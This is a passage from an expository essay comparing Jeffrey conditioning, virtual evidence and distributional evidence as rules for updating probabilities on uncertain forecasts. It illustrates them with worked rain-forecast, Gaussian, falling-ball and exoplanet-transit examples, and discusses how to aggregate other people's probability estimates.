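Jacobs points out that Jeffrey's rule changes nothing if q is what the model already predicted, whereas virtual evidence changes nothing if the likelihoods are all equal. For the listener at 40%, the two rules therefore move belief in opposite directions if the forecast is between 40% and 50%. The 45% forecast lowers the probability of rain to 35% when treated as a likelihood, but raises it to 45% under Jeffrey's rule.

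Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as "correction", because it adjusts the model to a state of affairs that differs from its prediction, and virtual evidence as "improvement", because it adds information to what the model already contains. He admits that this is vague guidance, and Munk and colleagues complain that researchers who compared the rules earlier avoided saying when each one applies.

Valtorta and colleagues study networks of software agents in which one agent has authority over each shared variable. When that agent reports a distribution, the others treat their own earlier belief as a guess and replace it with the report. This is correct if nothing the receiving agent knows, or learns later, could improve the report. Virtual evidence suits cases where the receiver has information about the variable that the sender lacks. For the rain forecast, it matters whether the listener's reasons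 for 40% include anything the forecaster hadn't considered.

Jacobs notes that counting cases gives some support to Jeffrey's rule. Suppose the forecaster said 70% on 1,000 days, and it rained on 700 of them. If three quarters of the rainy days and one third of the others fell in wet seasons, then 525 + 100 = 625 days fell in wet seasons, which matches the 62.5% that Jeffrey's rule gives. But this assumes that the forecaster's 70% is accurate in the long run, and that rainy days with this forecast are no more likely to fall in wet seasons than other rainy days.

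Jacobs and Stein draw a related distinction between learning about an individual and learning about a population. Suppose that it rains on seven days out of ten. If all ten days belong to one season in one region, and are independent given the season, each day of rain multiplies the odds on a wet season by 3 and each day without rain halves them, giving odds of about 273 : 1. If the days instead come from ten regions with unrelated seasons, each day is evidence only about its own region, and the expected number of regions in a wet season is 7 × 0.75 + 3 × 1/3 = 6.25. As a share of the ten regions, this is the 62.5% given by Jeffrey conditioning. Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, says the rules differ in how they treat several pieces of evidence and in whether they assume independence.

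*Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2025) also concerns populations, but its result differs from the minimum-change result above. It starts from observed frequencies of y and repeatedly applies Jeffrey's rule to the prior over x, using the original p(y | x) each time. Each round leaves the predicted frequencies at least as close to the observed ones as before. If it rains on 70% of days, two rounds raise the share of wet seasons from 0.5 to 0.625 and then 0.72, and the predicted frequency of rain from 0.40 to 0.45 and then 0.49. Repeating the update would be a mistake with a forecast for a single day, because one update already gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and hearing the same forecast again adds no information.

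### Does the order of updates matter?

Suppose one forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain and another then announces 60%. A listener who applies Jeffrey's rule each time ends with a 60% probability of rain and a 58.3% probability of a wet season. If the forecasts arrive in the other order, the listener ends with 70% and 62.5%. Each update replaces the previous marginal, so the earlier forecast has no effect on the result. With virtual evidence, both forecasts affect the result, and the updates commute, so the order doesn't matter.

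Some philosophers have considered this a defect. If two people learn the same things about tomorrow's weather in different orders, they should end up with the same beliefs.

The usual reply is that swapping the two endpoints doesn't swap the evidence. In the original order, the second update lowered the probability of rain from 70% to 60%, so it was evidence against rain, with a likelihood ratio of 9 : 14. In the reversed order, the listener first goes from 40% to 60%, which takes evidence for rain, with a ratio of 9 : 4. Swapping the likelihood ratios instead leaves the final probability unchanged.

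| Inputs, in order | Start | After one update | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints 0.7, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Endpoints 0.6, 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Ratios 3.5 : 1, 9 : 14 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Ratios 9 : 14, 3.5 : 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The philosopher Hartry Field laid the basis for this reply in 1978, when he rewrote Jeffrey's rule so that an experience contributes a factor rather than a final probability. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, argued that the charge depends on what counts as the same sensory experience. The same experience that takes someone to 70% from one starting probability would not take them to 70% from another. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, represented identical learning by identical Bayes factors, the ratios of new odds to old odds, and found that successive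 Jeffrey updates then "behave just as they should". Petersen (2008), in *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, restated this as a rule that if two people learn the same thing, their odds between any two basic possibilities must change by the same factor.

The update has to be expressed in odds, because ratios of probabilities don't carry over from one person to another. The forecast multiplied the first listener's probability of rain by 1.75, but doing the same for someone who began at 60% would give 105%. Wagner (2022), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, found that Jeffrey had made a subtle error about when such ratios can be used to make successive updates commute.

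Field's proposal has its own problem, which Daniel Garber raised in 1980. In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz (2018) describes a version in which someone looks twice at a tablecloth from the same spot in a dim room. The first look raises their probability that it is green from 0.3 to 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. A second, identical look should change very little. But if the experience always multiplies the odds by 3.5, the probability rises to 0.84 after the second look and 0.95 after a third, so the person becomes nearly certain without learning anything substantially new.

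The factor for the second look must therefore depend on what the first look revealed. Pearl's method has the same requirement, since two ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent given y. So Wagner showed that Jeffrey's rule is consistent, but not how to choose the factor for a given experience. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap raised this problem in letters to Jeffrey in 1957, and according to Schwarz, Jeffrey never solved it.

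Someone who hears a 70% forecast and then a 60% forecast has to decide whether the second replaces the first or counts as additional evidence. Replacement makes sense if the later forecaster knew everything the earlier one did, as with successive forecasts from one weather service. If the forecasters worked separately, applying Jeffrey's rule twice discards the earlier forecast.

Jacobs is less troubled by order effects, at least in a model of how people think. His example is the pair of sentences "Alice is pregnant; Bob visits Alice", which suggests a different story to most readers when the order is reversed.

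### Meeting several forecasts at once

Order also matters when forecasts concern different variables. Suppose the listener wants to adopt both the 70% forecast for rain and a climate agency's 50% forecast for a wet season. Using Jeffrey's rule to set the probability of rain to 0.7 moves the probability of a wet season to 0.625. Using the rule again to set the wet season back to 0.5 lowers the probability of rain to 0.653, and the reverse order also fails to match both forecasts.

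Peng and colleagues hold that if both distributions are true, both should survive the update. Iterative proportional fitting achieves this by cycling through the requirements and applying Jeffrey's rule to each in turn. In the example, rain stands at 0.653 after one cycle, 0.693 after two and 0.699 after three, always with the season at 0.5. The cells settle at these values:

| | Rain tomorrow | No rain tomorrow | Total |
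|---|---|---|---|
| Wet season | 0.435 | 0.065 | 0.50 |
| Dry season | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Among all distributions that meet both requirements, this one has the smallest divergence from the base model. It no longer satisfies rigidity with respect to the weather alone, because the agency's figure adds information about the season, which lowers the probability of a wet season given rain from 0.75 to 0.62.

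For a large network, listing every cell is impractical. Valtorta and colleagues built the cycle into a standard algorithm that groups the variables into clusters and passes updates between them. One version puts all the variables with required distributions into a single cluster, which saves time but can take a lot of memory. Peng and colleagues instead convert each step into virtual evidence with the formula q/p, recomputing p each time, so existing software can do the rest of the computation. On a network of 240 yes-or-no variables with four requirements, their method took 103 seconds when it updated the whole network at each step, and about 3 seconds when it first worked out the joint distribution of the six variables involved.

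The method fails if no distribution meets all the requirements. If one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and another gives 60% for the same rain, the method alternates between the two forever. To avoid this, Peng and colleagues also move the requirements towards the current model at each step, until they agree. Jiří Vomlel instead weights each source by its credibility. Both methods produce a compromise, but someone has to supply the weights or decide how to adjust the requirements.

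### Is every Jeffrey shift ordinary conditioning in disguise?

Pearl's extra node turns virtual evidence into a hard observation. Since the conversion formula turns Jeffrey's input into virtual evidence, it seems that Jeffrey's rule should also amount to conditioning on something. Diaconis and Zabell worked out when this is possible. They ask whether there is a larger probability space, containing the original one, with an event E such that conditioning on E produces the new probabilities. Such an event exists if and only if there is a number B, at least 1, such that

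p_new(ω) ≤ B p(ω)

for every basic possibility ω, which in the rain example means every cell of the table.

The condition is necessary because, if p_new comes from conditioning on an event E, then p_new(ω) = p(ω and E)/p(E). The numerator is at most p(ω), so the inequality holds with B = 1/p(E). The condition is also sufficient because we can construct E by giving it probability p_new(ω)/(B p(ω)) in each cell, and the condition ensures that this number is at most 1.

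The largest multiplier for the 70% forecast was 1.75, so B can be 1.75. The event E then has probability 1 if it rains and 0.5/1.75 = 2/7 if it doesn't. These are in the ratio 3.5 to 1, so E is the same as Pearl's extra node with the converted likelihoods.

Huttegger (2024) notes in *Superconditioning* that the condition only rules out raising a probability from zero when there are finitely many possibilities, but rules out more when there are infinitely many. Suppose a listener's probabilities for tomorrow's temperature, in whole degrees, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and a forecast has the same centre but a standard deviation of 6. Far from the centre, the forecast gives each temperature a higher probability than the listener does, and the ratio between the two grows without limit. The listener can adopt the forecast by Jeffrey's rule, but could not have reached it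 by conditioning on any event with positive probability.

Huttegger extends the theorem to someone who may end up with any of several posteriors. The whole set can come from conditioning if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors. This limits when a listener can rationally plan to adopt whatever the forecaster says. For a listener whose prior is 40%, the plan is fine if the forecaster will announce either 70% or 10%, because equal weights give 40%. If the only possible announcements are 70% and 50%, no weights give 40%. The listener already knows that they will end up higher, so they should raise their probability now. Huttegger concludes that a shift that fails the condition isn't a response to learning and is therefore irrational.

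Philosophers disagree about how much this vindicates Jeffrey's rule. David Lewis thought that an ideal reasoner always conditions on a proposition, and that Jeffrey's rule is advice for people who may mistake their evidence. Timothy Williamson considered the missing proposition a serious flaw in the rule. Huttegger answers that the theorem weakens both objections, since anyone who makes a permissible Jeffrey shift has an ideal counterpart who conditions. *Bayes rules all* (Gyenis 2014) goes further and treats Jeffrey's rule as a special case of Bayesian conditioning. One of its two arguments is that the propositions a person can learn form a larger set than the propositions whose probabilities they want to update.

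But in Diaconis and Zabell's proof, one first decides to move to 70% and then constructs an event that would have justified the move, so the construction can't be a reason for making it. Schwarz's proposal avoids this circularity. He imagines a mushroom-hunting robot that has a probability, set in advance, for each sensory signal in each kind of environment. When a signal arrives, the robot conditions on it. The signals can be bare tags such as "A" and "B", and the robot doesn't have to understand its own circuits. The update then produces the new probabilities of the environments instead of taking them as inputs.

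An online discussion, *Virtual evidence requires probability functions to take arguments*, concerns the same issue. Its title comes from a remark by Abram Demski, who defends Jeffrey's view, known as radical probabilism, that beliefs can change rationally without anything becoming certain. Probability theory starts with a fixed collection of events, and Demski says that virtual evidence adds new events at will. A commenter replies that the usual collection is large enough to contain a suitable event already.

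The rain example shows how this could be true. Suppose the base model also includes a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of the weather. The event "it rains, or the number is below 2/7" has probability 1 given rain and 2/7 given no rain. Conditioning on it raises the probability of rain to exactly 70% and the probability of a wet season to 62.5%, so the commenter is right about the mathematics. Demski accepts the point but doubts that this would still be virtual evidence in Pearl's sense, because the likelihoods in virtual evidence come from outside the model. His doubt is reasonable, since someone who hears a weather forecast learns nothing about that random number.

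Demski is mainly interested in changes of belief that come from thinking longer, with no new observation. Someone might run a quick check on a large number and become 95% sure that it is prime. A perfect reasoner would have known the answer from the start, so it is hard to say what they would have observed. Weather forecasts are easier in this respect because the listener observed the forecaster's announcement.

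## How much does the choice of rule change the answer?

In the rain example, Jeffrey conditioning gives a wet season a probability of 0.625 and virtual evidence gives it 0.587, a difference of about four percentage points. The difference can be much larger with other models and forecasts. Munk and colleagues compared the two rules on continuous quantities and added a third, distributional evidence.

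### Three kinds of statement

Munk and colleagues take the wording of the evidence literally. They distinguish three kinds of uncertain statement and assign a rule to each.

| What the statement gives | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A distribution for y | "Tomorrow has a 70% chance of rain" | Jeffrey conditioning |
| A distribution for y given x | "In the season we are in, it rains on 70% of days" | Distributional evidence |
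| An explicit likelihood | "This sky is 7/3 times as likely before rain as before a dry day" | Virtual evidence |

The first two statements both give a distribution for y, but for different reasons. In the first, the forecaster has learned about tomorrow from something outside the base model, such as a satellite image. In the second, the 70% is a property of the season itself, so it would still be 70% for someone who knew exactly which season it was. Forecasts are often ambiguous, since "a 70% chance of rain" could mean either. Munk and colleagues present the assignments as "proposed beliefs" about how to treat such statements, so the table is a reasoned convention, not a theorem.

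### Distributional evidence

Tolpin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Conditioning*, introduced the third rule under the name stochastic conditioning. It multiplies the prior of each x by a score and rescales:

score(x) = exp E_q[ln p(y | x)]

The exponent is the average log-likelihood of y, weighted by the stated distribution q.

The idea comes from repeated sampling. Suppose x is the unknown probability of a "yes", and k out of n observations were "yes". The likelihood of that sequence is xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If θ = k/n, the nth root of this likelihood is x^θ (1 − x)^(1 − θ), the contribution of one average observation. Tolpin and colleagues treat the distribution as one such observation, part "yes" and part "no".

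For a 70% forecast of rain, a wet season scores 0.6^0.7 × 0.4^0.3 = 0.531 and a dry season scores 0.2^0.7 × 0.8^0.3 = 0.303. The ratio of 1.75 raises the probability of a wet season to 0.637. Seven rainy days out of ten in the same season gave odds of about 273 to 1, and 1.75 is the tenth root of 273. The rule therefore gives a distribution the weight of one day, no matter how many days it is based on. Tolpin and colleagues explain the observed event as the proportions that would appear in infinitely many draws, but infinitely many days with 70% rain would make a wet season practically certain. Weighting the distribution as one observation is a choice, and someone who knows the number of days should use that number.

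The logarithm of the score equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p(y | x) from q, so the rule favours the x whose predictions are closest to the stated distribution. Suppose the base model had a third season in which it rains every day. Distributional evidence would give that season a score of zero, because it can't have 30% dry days. Virtual evidence of 0.7 : 0.3 would favour it over any other season, with a likelihood of 0.7. Excluding that season makes sense if the 70% is a frequency, but not if it expresses doubt about a single day.

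Tolpin and colleagues say they mean the former case, in which "a distribution is observed, and the observation is certain". One of their examples uses published quantiles of the populations of 100 municipalities in New York State to estimate the total for all 804. The resulting 95% interval, 9.6 to 17.2 million, contains the true total of 13.8 million and is narrower than the 6 to 20 million that an earlier analysis got from the full sample. Double counting may partly explain the narrower interval, because they also used the mean and standard deviation of the same sample to set the prior.

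Munk and colleagues divide the score by a constant Z(x), so that the scores of all possible distributions add up to 1 for each x. Tolpin and colleagues omit Z(x), which Munk and colleagues show amounts to changing the prior on x. In the rain example, dividing the score by its total over all forecasts from 0% to 100% lowers the probability of a wet season from 0.637 to 0.606.

*Active Inference in String Diagrams* (2023) derives the unnormalised rule from a theory that the brain predicts its inputs, and calls it the VFE update, after "variational free energy". Jacobs tests it in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* on a disease that affects 5% of people. The test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 40% of people without it, so the model predicts 42.5% positive results. If half the observed results are positive, the VFE update lowers the probability of disease to 3.1%, because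 the 40% rate among healthy people is closer to one half than the 90% rate among the sick. Jeffrey's rule raises the probability to 5.7%, and virtual evidence of 1 : 1 leaves it at 5%. The VFE update also lowers the predicted share of positive results to 41.6%, further from the observed 50%. Its predictions moved further from the observed results in 37 of the 100 combinations of results that Jacobs tried, which never happened with Jeffrey's rule.

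### One forecast, three bell curves

The clearest comparison uses normal distributions, for which every answer has an exact formula. In the first setting of Munk and colleagues' preprint, x has a prior mean and variance of 1. The forecast variable y equals x plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the base model gives y a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.09. The forecast gives y a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.

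A hard observation of y would move the mean of x 1/1.09 = 0.917 of the way from 1 to the observed value and leave x with a variance of 0.917 × 0.09 = 0.083. The three rules build on these results as follows.

- Jeffrey conditioning averages the hard-observation results over the forecast. The mean of x becomes 1 + 0.917 × 1 = 1.92. The variance is the 0.083 that would remain even if y were known, plus 0.917² × 1 for the uncertainty about y, which makes 0.92.
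- Virtual evidence treats the 2 as the reading of an instrument whose error has a variance of 1. The total noise between x and the reading is 0.09 + 1 = 1.09, so the mean moves by only 1/2.09 = 0.478 of the way, to 1.48. The variance falls to 0.52.
- Distributional evidence scores x by the average of (y − x)² under the forecast, which is (2 − x)² + 1. The final 1 is the forecast's variance. It is the same for every x, so it cancels, and the result is that of a hard observation of exactly 2, with a mean of 1.92 and a variance of 0.08.

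The three rules give very different probabilities that x exceeds 3. The prior probability was 2.3%. Jeffrey conditioning raises it to 13%, virtual evidence lowers it to 1.8%, and distributional evidence lowers it to less than 0.01%.

The published version of the paper uses different numbers. The table gives the posterior mean of x for all four settings, with the variance in brackets.

| Prior of x (mean ± s.d.) | Noise s.d. | Forecast (mean ± s.d.) | Jeffrey | Virtual | Distributional |
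|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ± 1 (preprint) | 0.3 | 2 ± 1 | 1.92 (0.92) | 1.48 (0.52) | 1.92 (0.08) |
| 0 ± 5 (preprint) | 0.5 | 2 ± 0.5 | 1.98 (0.49) | 1.96 (0.49) | 1.98 (0.25) |
| −10 ± 2 (published) | 1 | 2 ± 2 | −0.40 (3.36) | −4.67 (2.22) | −0.40 (0.80) |
| 0 ± 5 (published) | 2 | 2 ± 0.5 | 1.72 (3.63) | 1.71 (3.63) | 1.72 (3.45) |

Munk and colleagues call the three posteriors in the second row "indistinguishable". This is true of Jeffrey conditioning and virtual evidence, but distributional evidence gives a posterior with half their variance. The description fits the fourth row, where the published version raised the noise to 2 and the variances differ by only about 5%.

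Distributional evidence is the riskiest of the three rules for a forecast of a single value. In this model, it gives the same answer whether the forecaster says 2 ± 0.1 or 2 ± 100. That amounts to treating a future value as already observed. In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) list this among the common mistakes in reasoning about the future.

### When the rules agree

Spyra (2026), in *Evidence or Marginal?*, gives an exact formula for the gap between the other two rules when the forecast q serves as the virtual likelihood:

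p_virtual(x) − p_Jeffrey(x) = Cov_q(p(x | y), p(y)) / E_q[p(y)]

The covariance and the average both weight the values of y by the forecast. For a wet season, the covariance is −0.0175 and the average is 0.46. Dividing the first by the second gives a gap of −0.038, which matches 0.587 − 0.625. Virtual evidence gives less weight than the forecast does to outcomes that are less probable under the base model. Rain is such an outcome, and it makes a wet season more probable, so the gap is negative.

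The gap is zero if y carries no information about x. The two rules also agree when the base model's p(y) is flat over the values that the forecast allows. This is nearly true when the forecast is much narrower than p(y), because p(y) hardly changes over so short a range. Jeffrey conditioning and virtual evidence therefore give nearly the same answer in the second and fourth rows of the table. Distributional evidence agrees with them only if the forecast is also narrow compared with the noise between x and y, which is true only in the fourth row.

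A modeller can often tell in advance whether the choice matters. Jeffrey conditioning generally takes more computing than virtual evidence because it needs a posterior for each of many values drawn from the forecast, rather than just one. Munk and colleagues suggest that someone short of time could start with a rule that takes less computing and check the result with the appropriate rule later.

### Does the forecast fit the base model?

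Jeffrey's rule can always produce an answer, but the answer may conflict with the base model. Munk and colleagues call the rule consistent if one can add a variable for the forecaster's information to the base model and recover the stated forecasts by ordinary conditioning. This requires the base model's distribution of y to be a weighted average of all the forecasts that could have arrived, much as in Huttegger's theorem.

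That is hard to check, so they derive a simpler test from the identity

variance of y = average variance of the forecasts + variance of the forecast means

The last term can't be negative, so the variance of y in the base model must be at least the average variance of the forecasts. Information may make a particular forecast wider than the base model's distribution, but it can't make forecasts wider on average.

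In the rain example, the base model gives the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The earlier forecaster who says either 70% or 10%, equally often, has an average variance of 0.15 and passes the test. Passing is necessary for meeting Huttegger's condition but not sufficient, since the forecaster who says either 70% or 50% also passes, with 0.23, and fails the condition.

Virtual evidence and distributional evidence are always consistent, because both are defined by adding a new variable to the base model. But in distributional evidence, the new variable depends on x directly, not through y. Munk and colleagues consider this a drawback, since p(y | x) may describe a physical process and the new link does not.

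The first Gaussian setting passes the variance test because the base variance of 1.09 exceeds the forecast variance of 1. But the difference leaves only 0.09 for the variance of the forecast means, so they should lie around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A forecast mean of 2 is more than three standard deviations away. In the third row of the table, the forecast mean is twelve standard deviations from its expected value under the base model. The widest gaps between the rules therefore come from forecasts that are almost impossible under the base model if Jeffrey's reading is right. To move y from a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.09 to a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, virtual evidence would have to be a bell curve centred on 13.1. A listener who receives such a forecast has reason to doubt the model or the forecast before choosing a rule. Munk and colleagues also recommend revising the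 model or getting better data when the two conflict.

### The falling ball

Their second experiment uses the falling-ball example with specific values. A student times a drop of one metre. The prior for the acceleration due to gravity, g, is uniform between 8 and 12 m/s². The fall takes √(2/g) seconds, plus a model error with a standard deviation of 0.005 s for effects such as air resistance. The stopwatch shows 0.43 s, but a perfect measurement would have shown about 0.45 s.

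In the published version, the student is equally likely to press the button too early or too late, and the timing error has a standard deviation of 0.025 s. This describes how readings scatter around the true time, so virtual evidence is correct by assumption. Both virtual evidence and Jeffrey conditioning leave the true value of 9.81 well within the plausible range. Distributional evidence almost rules it out because it treats 0.43 s as exact. That time points to a g of about 10.8, so 9.81 would require a model error of more than four standard deviations.

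The two milder posteriors still differ. About 19% of the Jeffrey forecast lies below 0.408 s, a shorter time than any g up to 12 can produce without model error. Jeffrey conditioning preserves this probability, which concentrates near g = 12, whereas under virtual evidence the prior reduces it.

The variance of the fall time in the base model is about 0.0007 s². The published error of 0.025 s has a smaller variance, 0.000625 s², so Jeffrey conditioning passes the variance test. The preprint used an error of 0.03 s and stipulated Jeffrey conditioning as the correct rule. That error has a variance of 0.0009 s², which fails the test, but the preprint reports a pass because it prints 0.003² instead of 0.03².

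Even the published numbers do not meet the full condition. A forecast of 0.43 ± 0.025 s assigns about 5% probability to times below 0.39 s, while the base model assigns them about two in a million. If every reading led to a forecast of this width, no weighted average of the forecasts could reproduce the base model. This does not affect the published conclusion, which relies on virtual evidence, but it shows that passing the variance test guarantees little.

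### The transits of Kepler-90g

The third experiment concerns a planet that slightly dims its star each time it passes in front of it, an event called a transit. Astronomers commonly estimate the transit times first and then infer the orbit from those estimates, so the evidence for the second step is uncertain. Munk and colleagues simulated seven transits of a planet modelled on Kepler-90g, which has a period of 210 days. They assumed an error of 20 minutes in the transit times and a further 10 minutes for distrust of the orbital model, and they stipulated that Jeffrey conditioning was the correct rule. The three rules agreed on the shape and orientation of the orbit, but Jeffrey conditioning gave a significantly different posterior for the period.

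This result is harder to interpret than the others. A single planet's transits are evenly spaced, except for errors in the times. If those errors are independent, fitting a straight line to seven transit times gives the period a standard deviation of about 4.2 minutes under both Jeffrey conditioning and virtual evidence, and 1.9 minutes under distributional evidence. Distributional evidence should therefore have been the rule that differed from the other two. The experiment used approximate inference, which may account for some of the reported difference.

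Jeffrey conditioning also appears to be inconsistent here. The theorem has a separate condition for forecasts that treat several quantities as independent, which requires each quantity to have its own latent variable. The transits fail this condition because all seven share one orbit. The condition is stricter than necessary, because its proof doesn't account for dependences that happen to cancel, but a direct check fails as well. The first transit time minus twice the second plus the third would be zero if the spacing were perfectly even. This quantity has a standard deviation of 24 minutes under the base model and 49 minutes under the forecast. Forecasts can't be wider than the base model on average, and that applies to combinations of times as well as single times.

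### Who decides which reading is correct?

In each of these experiments, Munk and colleagues define one reading as correct and measure how far the others depart from it. The results show how much error a misreading can cause, but they can't establish which reading is right for a real forecast. In the falling-ball experiment, for example, they changed the correct rule from Jeffrey conditioning to virtual evidence between the preprint and the published version, while the stopwatch time stayed at 0.43 s.

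Spyra's simulations also vary the source of the distribution. In them, an artificial neuron stores a joint distribution of its inputs and output and receives a distribution instead of exact inputs. Spyra measured the error as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With two correlated inputs, the median errors were as follows.

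| What the supplied distribution represents | Virtual evidence | Jeffrey conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence about each input, without the model's prior | 0.008 | 0.028 |
| The full posterior of the inputs, prior included | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| The distribution that the inputs really follow | 0.024 | 0.010 |

Virtual evidence does badly in the second row because it counts the prior twice. The ranking of the rules reverses when the source of the distribution changes, as the theory predicts. This reversal is less reliable in larger models. With four or eight inputs, it disappeared in the simplest type of neuron, whose own approximation errors were larger than the difference between the rules.

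Real data may not show which choice is right. Bånkestad, Barman and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized conditional inference under changing parameter information in small-angle X-ray scattering*, infer the structure of cellulose fibrils in paper from the way they scatter X-rays. Their method accepts either a reported value with an error, which it treats as a likelihood, or an assumed distribution that the current measurement cannot change, as in Jeffrey conditioning. They used the second option to study how the fibrils change as paper takes up moisture. When they fixed the density and average radius of the fibrils at their distribution for dry paper, the median change in the smallest gap between fibrils was −0.01 nanometres. When they also fixed the spread of fibril sizes, it was +0.16 nanometres. Both versions reproduced the measured curves about equally well.

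They therefore check separately whether supplied information is compatible with the measurement. In a simulated case where the true gap was 0.41 nanometres, they supplied a false report of 1.00 ± 0.10. The update showed no sign of trouble, but its 90% interval for the number of fibrils excluded the true number. The compatibility check flagged the report, which fell below the lowest 0.1% of reports expected from the measurement.

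## When can a forecast distribution serve as a likelihood?

A 70% forecast of rain usually reflects both new data and the forecaster's prior π, the distribution over y that the forecaster held before seeing the data. The listener has to remove π before using the forecast as a likelihood.

### Dividing out the forecaster's prior

Let d be the forecaster's data, such as a satellite image. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule reports

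q(y) ∝ π(y) p(d | y)

Dividing by π(y) leaves the likelihood of the data:

λ(y) = q(y) / π(y) ∝ p(d | y)

The listener can work this out without seeing the image. The result depends heavily on the forecaster's prior. The table shows how a listener whose base model gives rain a probability of 0.4 would update on a 70% forecast.

| Forecaster's prior for rain | Evidence, rain : no rain | Listener's new P(rain) | Listener's new P(wet season) |
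|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.5 : 1 | 0.700 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 7 : 3 | 0.609 | 0.587 |
| 0.7 | 1 : 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 7 : 12 | 0.280 | 0.450 |

The choice between virtual evidence and Jeffrey conditioning depends on the probability the forecaster started with. If the forecaster started at even odds, a 70% forecast reflects evidence of 7 : 3, and the listener can enter the forecast directly as virtual evidence. If the forecaster started at 0.4, as the listener did, updating on the forecaster's evidence gives the same result as Jeffrey conditioning, which always divides q by the listener's p(y). If the forecaster thought 70% all along, the forecast adds no new evidence. A forecaster who started at 80% has become less confident of rain, so the listener should too.

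*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) calls the report that carries no news the "break-even" point. In its example, friends in Southern California are planning a day at the beach. It is sunny there 80% of the time, so a friend who gives an 80% chance of sun on Saturday tells the others nothing new. The paper also uses the break-even point to correct for bias. If a basketball fan is too optimistic about the home team, a listener might treat the fan's 60% as neutral, even if 60% was never the fan's prior.

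Break-even points depend on the event. Suppose two people each give a fair die a 1/6 chance of landing on six, which is odds of 1 : 5. Multiplying their odds together would give 1 : 25, which is absurd. Dividing that by the break-even odds, also 1 : 5, gives 1 : 5 again. *On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates* makes the general point that a combined probability should depend on the event as well as on the numbers people state.

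### Where did the forecaster start?

Forecasters rarely state their priors, but a listener can sometimes infer them. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) notes that people often describe how their opinion has changed, that some fields have a conventional prior, and that two people with similar backgrounds may have started from similar views. For a rain forecast, the long-run frequency of rain is a natural guess at the prior.

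Successive forecasts from one service can also supply a likelihood ratio. If the service put the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Thursday and at 70% on Friday, its odds moved from even to 7 : 3, so the data that arrived in between favor rain by a likelihood ratio of 7 : 3. This is the right factor for a listener who has already taken Thursday's forecast into account.

A listener with only a rough idea of π can try a range of values. If the forecaster's prior was between 0.3 and 0.5, the evidence favours rain by between 5.4 : 1 and 7 : 3. The listener's probability of rain is then between 0.61 and 0.78, and the probability of a wet season is between 0.59 and 0.66.

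All this assumes that the forecaster properly used the prior, and many people don't. In *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, Kong, Wang and Wang (2024) consider a disease that affects 15% of people and a test that is 80% accurate. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 41%, but many people would answer 80%. That answer ignores the prior, so it is already a likelihood, and dividing it by the 15% prior would be a mistake.

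They model the cases in between with an exponent a, which ranges from 0 for someone who ignores the prior to 1 for a perfect Bayesian:

reported odds = (prior odds)ᵃ × likelihood ratio

Suppose 15% of patients have a disease, and two doctors using different tests tell a patient that she has a 70% and a 60% chance of having it. If the tests are independent given her condition, her probability of disease is 95% if both doctors are perfect Bayesians and 38% if both ignored the prior. If both gave the prior half weight (a = 0.5), it is 78%, and she can calculate this without knowing how common the disease is. Each doctor's odds already include the square root of the prior odds, so multiplying the two doctors' odds includes the prior odds exactly once.

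In an online study, Kong and colleagues collected predictions for tens of thousands of such problems. About 57% of the predictions fell outside the range between the answer that ignores the prior and the answer given by Bayes' rule. About 19% repeated the prior, so a listener can learn nothing about the data from them. So even someone who knows the prior may not be able to recover the evidence from an amateur's forecast.

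### Counting the same data twice

Knowing π is still not enough, because the data behind the forecast must also meet two independence conditions. Given y, the data must be independent of the data the listener has already used. Given y, they must also be independent of x. If r stands for the listener's data, the conditions are

p(d | y, r) = p(d | y) and p(d | y, x) = p(d | y)

Breaking the condition on r leads to double counting. Suppose two forecasters both start at 40% and both announce a 70% chance of rain. If they used separate data, each forecast multiplies the odds of rain by 3.5. The listener's odds go from 2 : 3 to 8.2 : 1, a probability of 0.89, and the probability of a wet season rises to 0.70. If both forecasters read the same satellite image correctly, the second forecast adds nothing, and the probabilities should stay at 0.70 for rain and 0.625 for a wet season. The announcements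 are identical in both cases, so the listener has to know whether the forecasters used the same data.

The listener's own data can overlap with the forecaster's in the same way. *Updating on the evidence of others* describes someone who sees a poll, becomes 70% confident that a party will win a majority, and then meets a rational person who is 80% confident. If the other person has seen the same poll and some further data, the listener should move to 80%. If the other person relied on entirely separate polls, the listener should go higher than 80%, to 90% if both had started at even odds.

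Conversation can make people's evidence overlap. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, three people start at even odds on a proposition and see separate evidence. One moves to a probability of 0.8 and the other two move to 0.6 each. Combining the three opinions gives 0.9. But if the two at 0.6 have already talked and moved to 0.69, each of their opinions reflects the evidence of both. Someone who treats the new opinions as independent counts that evidence twice and gets 0.95.

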